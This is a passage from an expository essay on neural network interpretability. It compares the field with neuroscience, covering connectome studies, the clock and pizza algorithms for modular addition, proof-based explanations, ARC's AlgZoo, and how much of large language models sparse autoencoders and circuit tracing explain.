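Jonas and Kording agree that brains differ greatly from the processor they studied, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay proposes trying the methods on artificial networks, which are more like brains because they learn their tasks and spread computation over many simple units. Researchers can also test any conclusion about these networks straight away.

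Some interpretability methods, including automatic circuit finders and parameter decomposition, have since passed tests on small networks with known answers. Lindsay would give these successes less weight, because people who know the answer may steer a method towards it, and because test cases with neat answers favour methods that look for neat answers. She prefers to test methods on trained networks whose algorithms nobody knows. She would count a method as successful if it suggests a new experiment and correctly predicts the result.

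Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. The method under test separates the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. She proposed this test but doesn't report a result. Even if the prediction succeeded, several explanations could have made the same prediction.

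For decades neuroscientists could record only one cell at a time, and they assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks that cast doubt on this assumption. In these studies, such selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

### What a wiring diagram gives

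A connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons in a nervous system, is the closest thing in biology to having a network's weights. In 1986 biologists published one for the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. They traced the connections through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes gaps in this map, especially in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. The paper also says that wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

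Wiring does suggest hypotheses about how a nervous system works. Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016), in *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, found that two neurons are more likely to be connected if they share many neighbours. Groups of neurons with shared neighbours formed layers. In simulations, groups near the senses amplified signals and held them briefly, and groups near the muscles kept activity synchronised.

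Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel in the living worm. They used light to activate individual neurons in the head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, and experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that neurons release outside their synapses, the contact points shown on the map.

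Researchers therefore combine the wiring with recordings of neural activity, or use recordings alone. An abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) describes models trained on recordings of about 150 head neurons to predict each neuron's activity from its own past and the activity of the others. Such a model may predict well without explaining what the activity is for. Nearly forty years after the first map, researchers still cannot predict from the wiring alone how a worm's nervous system will respond, let alone what the whole animal will do.

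The fruit fly's brain is far larger, but researchers have successfully modeled part of it. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the same connections as the fly's motion-detecting pathways, which include 64 types of cell. The map of these connections didn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds, so they trained those values until the network could detect motion in videos. Although they didn't fit the network to recordings of neural activity, its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of flies.

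This worked because the researchers already knew what the pathways were for. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried the harder task of predicting function from wiring. He proposed that six types of cell in the fly's visual system encode the orientation of what the fly sees and help it see shapes. Experiments still had to test this. Different analyses of the wiring can also lead to different conclusions about how the brain works. A short path links any two neurons in the fly's brain, which suggests that signals could spread widely. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models the dynamics and finds small circuits that have little effect on one another. It calls for experiments that stimulate neurons to find out how far signals spread.

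For an artificial network, researchers already have the connection strengths that were missing from the fly's map, as well as every activation, so they start with the information these fly studies hope to obtain. The second ingredient, a known task, is harder to supply. Researchers can infer a good deal about what a small visual circuit must compute from the fact that it detects motion, but knowing that a language model predicts the next token tells them almost nothing about what one part of it is for.

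### Easier and harder than a brain

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Usually a sample of cells, with noise | Every activation, exactly |
| Repetition | The brain's state changes between trials | The same input can give the same activations every time |
| Intervention | Slow and often imprecise | Any value, at any point |
| History | Evolution, with related species to compare | No evolution, but a training run that researchers can save and repeat |
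| Visible divisions | Regions and cell types | Layers and attention heads, with few visible divisions inside them |
| Lifetime of the subject | A species changes slowly | Developers may replace a model within months |

The first three rows favour interpretability. When a brain study gives a puzzling result, researchers can blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's alertness. Lindsay points out that they don't have this excuse with an artificial network, so a failure to explain it must come from the analysis. Researchers can also repeat an analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, the control that the dead-salmon study recommends.

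Biologists often infer that a structure matters because many species have kept it for millions of years, and they compare it with simpler versions in related animals. Neural networks have no evolutionary history, so these arguments aren't available for them, but they do have a training history. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, the researcher Naomi Saphra said that nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. She was adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution. The neuron that went from detecting "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is evidence for her view, and saved training checkpoints record a network's history more completely than fossils record evolution. Her approach would be much less appealing if studying these histories rarely explained more than studying the final weights.

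Brain researchers have the advantage of anatomy, though Jonas and Kording warn that specialists disagree about where to draw the boundaries between regions. In the fly, a cell type recurs many times across the visual field, so Lappalainen and colleagues could fit one set of values for each type instead of each cell. The neurons in a language model's MLP layer all have the same form and differ only in their weights, so researchers have to discover any types from what the neurons do.

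The 1986 map of the worm's nervous system still describes worms today, but a map of a commercial language model may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping an old model such as GPT-2 as a standard subject, as geneticists do with fruit flies, but they then have to show that their findings hold for newer models.

### A natural history of models

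In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) accept that they are at an early stage and choose their methods accordingly. They compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They intend their tool for tracing how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer to work like a microscope, which let people see cells before anyone had a theory of them, though they add that features are much less well defined than cells. They think a field that still lacks the right concepts should describe what it finds, since description has often come before new ideas in biology.

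The researchers mainly argue that guessing a mechanism is usually harder than testing it. A probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for, but training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think of. In one case, they found that the model chose a rhyme before it wrote the line. They say that once they have traced the steps behind an answer, they can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer.

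This approach can easily give too favourable an impression. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. They judge that they wouldn't have guessed some of the mechanisms in advance, but they didn't record their guesses beforehand or run a blind comparison. Researchers could run one by asking two groups to predict the effects of new interventions and showing the traced steps to only one group. If both groups did equally well, the tracing method would be adding little.

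Descriptions also have to carry over from one model to another. If most didn't, at least in part, a natural history of models would be a collection of unrelated observations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models of different sizes for neurons that track over 100 properties of text. They found, for example, neurons that respond to French. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has 6.9 billion. So the same kind of neuron may appear in several models but matter much less in some.

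*Interpretability through two lenses* recommends looking for simple general principles, as physicists do, in addition to dissecting models into parts. For example, physicists can use a simple law to predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Similar laws for networks would still apply after any one model was replaced. They might do little to explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, and the approach would fail if the laws stopped holding when developers changed the architecture or the training data.

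Gurnee and colleagues think people can understand the rich structure in language models, and they urge researchers to work more like biologists or neuroscientists and "just start looking". The history of biology gives some support to this optimism. Lazebnik recalls the shock when a chemist made urea from inorganic materials about two hundred years ago, because many people had believed that only a vital force in living organisms could produce such substances. He thinks biologists who consider cells too special for engineering methods are making a similar mistake.

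But people remember the systems that turned out to be ones that could be explained, so a few successes don't show that every complicated system has a manageable explanation. The optimists' case about networks would be weaker if the catalogue of features kept growing for years while the unexplained part hardly shrank and predictions didn't improve. Biology has had periods like this. When Lazebnik wrote, there were more than 23,000 publications on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and he thought its function was becoming more mysterious.

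## Has any network been completely understood?

Researchers have claimed full understanding of only a few trained networks, all tiny and each trained on one mathematical task. For such tasks, researchers can work out every right answer in advance and often run the network on every possible input. The best-known case is a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they fully reverse engineered its algorithm.

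The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the sums of these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then it must have learned something more general than a list of sums.

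### Adding on a circle

Remainders work like the hours on a clock, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. The transformer gives each number a position on a circle, which it stores as the cosine and sine of an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, and the algorithm adds 10 and 3 as follows.

1. Look up the two positions. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
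2. Combine them with the trigonometric identities for a sum of angles:

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

3. Give each possible answer c the score 0.87 · cos(30c) + 0.5 · sin(30c), which is the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

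The algorithm never has to subtract 12, because a full turn ends where it began.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The transformer therefore uses five circles. Counting from 0 to 113 goes around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively, and these numbers are the network's five key frequencies. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer may score well on some circles but badly on others. The table shows this for an answer that is off by 8, with all the circles counted equally (the trained network weights them somewhat differently).

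| Frequency | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

### The evidence for the account

Nanda and colleagues found these waves at each stage of the network. The table that turns each number into activations contained six frequencies of non-negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output could be almost entirely described by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activation.

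They then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
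| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| For comparison, equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.73 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network does slightly better without all the other frequencies, which look like residue from training. But the formulas don't describe the network completely, since the five waves account for 95% of the variance in its output scores.

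The account also explains the delay in learning. At checkpoints during training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Accuracy improved as training removed the memorised answers. The network would have seemed to learn addition suddenly if judged only by its accuracy.

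The identities in step 2 require multiplication, but a relu neuron only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the account describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some seemed to use the algorithm above, which the paper calls the clock. Others had attention heads fixed to give every token the same weight. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two positions, which requires no multiplication, and then doubled the angle of the result.

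On the 12-hour clock, the positions of 10 and 3 average to the point (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The average of 12 and 1 also lies at 15 degrees and gives the same answer. The averages of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the circle divides into slices, which is why the method is called pizza.

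The average of 10 and 3 lies 0.26 from the centre of the circle, and the average of 12 and 1 lies 0.97 from it. The pizza algorithm's score for the right answer is proportional to this distance, so the score is lower when the inputs are far apart on the circle. The algorithm fails when the inputs are exact opposites, because their average is always the centre. It can't distinguish 10 and 4 from 9 and 3, for example, although the answers should be 2 and 12.

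Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, but its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. A clock network with three circles got every sum right, and even with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

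Both networks add perfectly when intact, so testing their answers could not have shown that they work differently. Which algorithm appeared depended on the network's width and on how freely its attention could vary. Many networks used neither algorithm in the form described. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% placed the numbers in near-perfect circles, and among deeper ones only 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Because they varied the attention on purpose, these figures don't show how common each solution is in ordinary training, but they do show that an explanation of how one network adds may not apply to others.

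Yip and colleagues later worked out how the neurons of a pizza network double an angle. Each neuron has its own phase φ, which sets the angle at which it responds most strongly. If s is half the angle of the sum, the neuron's activation is proportional to relu(cos(s + φ)). Its weight to the answer c is proportional to the cosine of c's angle plus 2φ, so the phase has doubled between input and output. When many neurons with evenly spread phases are added up, the total is close to an integral that can be solved exactly:

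∫ relu(cos(s + φ)) · cos(angle of c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2s − angle of c)

The right-hand side is the clock's score for c, multiplied by a constant. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so together the neurons can perform a computation that no single ReLU neuron can.

The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the whole network's scores and the pizza formula only 86%, which was puzzling because this network's fixed attention cannot do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. The neurons also carry a second, much weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds most to the right answer's score when the two inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. The unexplained part of the output seemed to be noise in the transformer that adds modulo 113, but in this network a part small enough to be mistaken for noise was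 correcting the main algorithm's errors.

### Combining shuffles

Addition with remainders is one of a family of tasks that mathematicians call group multiplication. Another is combining rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Unlike in addition, the order can affect the result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for the whole family. The network stores each element a as a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining their elements. It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the combination of the two inputs, because the reverse of c then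 undoes their product. For remainders, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the clock.

Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of matrices in a network with one hidden layer that they trained on shuffles of five items. One set consists of single numbers, +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together, the two sets account for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers could also extract the matrix for the right answer from the neurons' activations. Which sets a network used, and how many, varied between networks and depended partly on the random starting weights. The researchers concluded that the algorithm was universal but that each network's choice of matrices was arbitrary.

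The first half of that conclusion did not hold up. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that Stander and others reverse engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found that they use cosets instead of multiplying matrices. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share a certain property, such as the 24 shuffles that move the first object to third place. A network can compute which cosets contain the answer and pick the shuffle that is in all of them.

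The earlier account could pass its tests even if it were wrong, as a short calculation shows. For the 4 × 4 matrices, a candidate's score equals the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2. A network that checks cosets can check whether the candidate puts each object in the right place and count those that are. Its scores would be the same apart from the constant 1. Even finding the matrix in the activations is weak evidence, because the matrix can be worked out from where each object goes. To decide between the accounts, researchers have to look at what individual neurons compute on the way to the scores.

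The tests of the matrix account were therefore valid but limited. They showed that the output had the predicted form and that the network relied on the predicted information. These results are mostly evidence of behavioural faithfulness, but the two accounts differ in their intermediate steps.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that cosets also explain addition, and that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to one coset, and only one number below 91 is in both.

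Since 59 and 113 are primes, they don't split up this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are nearly indistinguishable at a given frequency. At frequency 14, for instance, the right answer and an answer that is off by 8 belong to the same group, but frequency 35 separates them. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This prediction closely matched the number of frequencies they counted in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes.

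In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. These inputs filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network. They would have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the inputs' variance. Only a network that received its two inputs side by side, without attention or addition, formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring).

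If this is right, at least one network passed the tests for the clock algorithm while combining its inputs as the pizza algorithm does. Much of the account of the transformer trained on addition modulo 113 would still stand, since its circles at the input and waves at the output are compatible with either algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues described both the attention heads and most neurons with products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues find that sums of waves fit the first layer's neurons best.

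Whether there is one algorithm depends on how much detail an explanation must include. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The description "use several frequencies, each of which rules out some wrong answers" may well be true of every network that learned to add, but it is less specific than the clock or the pizza. Someone who wanted to predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong would need the extra detail.

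### Explanations that shorten a proof

In nearly all of these studies, researchers checked their explanation by running the network on all or many inputs. Gross and others (2024) instead proposed that an explanation counts as understanding to the degree that it shortens a proof of how well the network performs, and Yip and colleagues adopted this standard.

Gross and others tried this on small transformers with attention but no MLP layers, trained to find the largest of several numbers. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) describes a version of the task in which the network receives k whole numbers between 1 and n and gives a probability for each possible maximum. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, of which there are 16.8 million for four numbers between 1 and 64. This gives an exact result but uses no knowledge of how the network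 works.

Suppose that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this to replace millions of runs with a few thousand short calculations. For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, we calculate from the weights how much attention the smaller number receives relative to the larger. If the smaller never receives more than a tenth as much, the largest of four numbers always receives at least 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%, of the attention. We then check that this much attention is enough for the network to copy each of the 64 numbers correctly.

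The shorter proof gives a looser guarantee because it has to allow for the worst pair on every list. On most lists, the smaller numbers may each receive only a hundredth as much attention as the largest, which would leave the largest with 97%. A longer proof could treat lists with close numbers separately and guarantee more for the others. Proofs can range from checking every input, which gives an exact result, to checking nothing, which guarantees nothing, and a good explanation makes it possible to get a tight guarantee from a short proof.

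Small unexplained effects can ruin a proof that a network performs well, because the proof has to cover the case where they all push in the same harmful direction. For example, if each other number in a list can get up to a tenth as much attention as the largest, then in a list of forty numbers the largest is guaranteed only 20% of the attention, even if the network handles such lists well.

Yip and colleagues ran into this problem with the neurons of their pizza network. They first compared the neurons' total with the exact integral on every input, then used only the weights to derive a limit on the difference. An error of 1 would mean the explanation gives no information about the output.

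| Frequency | Measured error | Limit proved from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The limits are below 1, so the explanation is informative, but they are more than ten times the real errors. The proof assumes that each rectangle misses the curve by as much as the curve's steepest slope would allow, and that no two errors cancel, although many do in the network. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles, and they had no efficient way to calculate the cancellation.

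They also retrained the network from 150 other starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, as the explanation requires. For most frequencies in those networks, the measured errors were below 0.1.

This standard has an advantage over ablation, since a vague explanation can pass many ablation tests but won't shorten a proof. It is also harsh, because a correct explanation may still give a loose limit if nobody has found the right inequality. And a person may not be able to follow a proof that a computer can check quickly.

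### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Addition and shuffles have a rich mathematical theory, which researchers could draw on when interpreting the networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on tasks that are just as easy to state but have less theory behind them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

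ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each:

new state = relu(A · old state + B · next number)

When the list ends, a final set of weights turns the state into a score for each position.

| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
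| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

ARC explains a network's accuracy by deriving it from the weights, without running the network on examples. The practical test is whether this gives as good an estimate as random examples would for the same amount of computing. (ARC also has a stricter test, based on how surprising the accuracy remains once someone has the explanation.)

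With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the smallest network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. One of its two neurons computes how far the second number exceeds the first, and the other how far the first exceeds the second. After the network reads 3 and then 5, the neurons hold relu(5 − 3) = 2 and relu(3 − 5) = 0. The network then scores the two positions 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position.

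The trained network does much the same, but its weights are uneven. The difference between its scores is always a positive multiple of one number minus a positive multiple of the other, and the two multipliers depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, one multiplier is larger in a way that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the multipliers are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to do as well.

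This is probably the strongest claim to complete understanding that anyone has made for a trained network, but it rests on checking regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate roughly matched random testing. For the network with 432 weights, checking regions was not feasible.

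There the researchers looked for features instead, and found several. One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more each hold a maximum minus the latest number. One of these maxima covers every number so far, and the other two each leave out one recent number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task because leaving out each number in turn and taking the lowest maximum gives the second-largest number. For the list 4, 9, 7, the maxima are 9, 7 and 9, and the lowest is 7. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

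But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons. The account covers five of them, and most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network, and it couldn't track the errors in its approximate descriptions. It therefore has a plausible idea of how a network could do the task and a partial description of this one, but it can't derive the 95.3%. ARC has made that derivation a public challenge.

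People who took up the challenge have got further with some of the other neurons. One found that a simple formula closely fits four neurons' inputs from the previous state (R² of 0.99). It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so few neurons can be dismissed as noise. They also found that the state moves along a spiral whose angle encodes position. Both described their accounts as incomplete, and neither had derived the accuracy from the weights. In an August 2026 talk on these networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still called them uninterpreted.

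Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. ARC concludes that researchers will have to understand networks like those in AlgZoo before they can fully understand a large language model, and that understanding networks with a few hundred weights should become routine before anyone tries to understand one with billions.

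## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a language model they have explained. They report at least five kinds of percentage, each measuring something different.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | How much of the variation in the activations the explanation's parts reproduce |
| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts when the reproduction replaces the activations |
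| Units labelled | The share of neurons or dictionary items with a description that passes some test |
| Prompts explained | The share of inputs for which researchers can give a satisfying account of the answer |
| Behaviour predicted | The share of outputs that the explanation gets right |

In the XOR network, a description of the hidden layer can keep most of the variance without preserving the outputs. On the four inputs, the layer's states are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose we describe the layer using only the direction along which these states vary most, about (0.87, 0.48), and move each state to the nearest point on the line through their average in that direction. This keeps 93% of the variance, but the outputs become 0.59, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.38 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0.

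To score the loss, we need a baseline. If we replace every state with the average state, (1, 0.25), the output is always 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. With the one-direction description it is 0.244, and with the real states it is 0:

loss recovered = (0.25 − 0.244) / (0.25 − 0) = about 2%

If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the description still gives the right answer for three of the four inputs, or 75%. We could also claim to have labelled 100% of the hidden neurons, since we know what h1 and h2 do.

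The variance score is so high because it measures how much the activations change, regardless of whether the change matters later. The output depends on h1 − 2·h2, which hardly varies along the direction we kept. Loss recovered avoids this problem, but it can also make an explanation look better than it is, because the baseline usually performs very badly. If a language model has a loss of 2 when intact, 10 with a layer removed and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 95%. Yet a rise from 2 to 2.4 could erase much of what the model gained from training, as Bushnaq warned.

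### Millions of dictionary items

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, at a single layer halfway through the model. Each autoencoder reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. But many features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

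| Items in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working items. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the share of items that don't work.

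Many of the working items had clear labels. One was strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of this item's activations, and by its ratings all the strong ones fitted the label. This shows that the bridge is present when the item is strongly active. It was harder to test whether the item is active whenever the text mentions the bridge. An item that missed half the mentions could still pass the first test, so a high share of labelled items doesn't guarantee that the labels cover what the model has learned. The same caution applies to Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

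### A replacement for the MLP layers

An autoencoder describes the activations at one layer but not how the model gets from one layer to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a dictionary that imitates what the MLP layers do. Each item reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

a_ℓ = jumprelu(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

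ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of the items that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ estimates the MLP's real output, y_ℓ. The matrices E and D are learned, and jumprelu sets any value below a threshold to zero. The dictionary is called a cross-layer transcoder. Replacing all the MLPs with it gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to label than neurons.

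They tried this first on a small language model with 18 layers. Their largest dictionary for it, with 10 million items, had a reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer. As a rough illustration, a replacement with a 96% chance of preserving the right answer at each of the 17 MLP layers would preserve it through all of them only half the time.

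To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. At each layer they add back the error, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, as a term that nobody can interpret. They also keep each attention head's weights on the tokens the same as in the original model. The corrected version exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms supply whatever the dictionary missed.

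With those parts fixed, the input to each item is a simple sum of contributions from earlier items, error terms and the tokens of the prompt. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow, with the strength

activation of the earlier item × weight from the earlier item to the later one

Each arrow's weight adds up all the direct routes between two nodes through the residual stream and the fixed attention. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then group the remaining nodes by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough.

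### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers trained a dictionary with 30 million items for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the prompts they traced was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95. The graph shows two main paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer.

1. Some items respond to the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Others respond to their rough sizes.
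2. At the equals sign, one item is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Another is active when the numbers are near 36 and 60.
3. The first of these activates an item for "the sum ends in 5", and the second activates one for "the sum is near 92".
4. Together they favour 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The items in step 2 work like entries in an addition table. The model needs something like them because a single item that took its input directly from the two numbers couldn't be active only when the sum is 5. Its input would be a contribution from each number, added together, and would have to be positive for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the same four contributions make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those inputs would also be positive, and the item (with a threshold of zero) would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A network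 without a hidden layer can't compute XOR for the same reason.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing items in the original model. When they suppressed the items for a last digit, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the items for approximate size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the items for approximate size had the opposite effect. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits.

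These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate. They are weaker evidence for the details, because the researchers held attention fixed and pushed items to the negative of their usual values, which the model may never do by itself.

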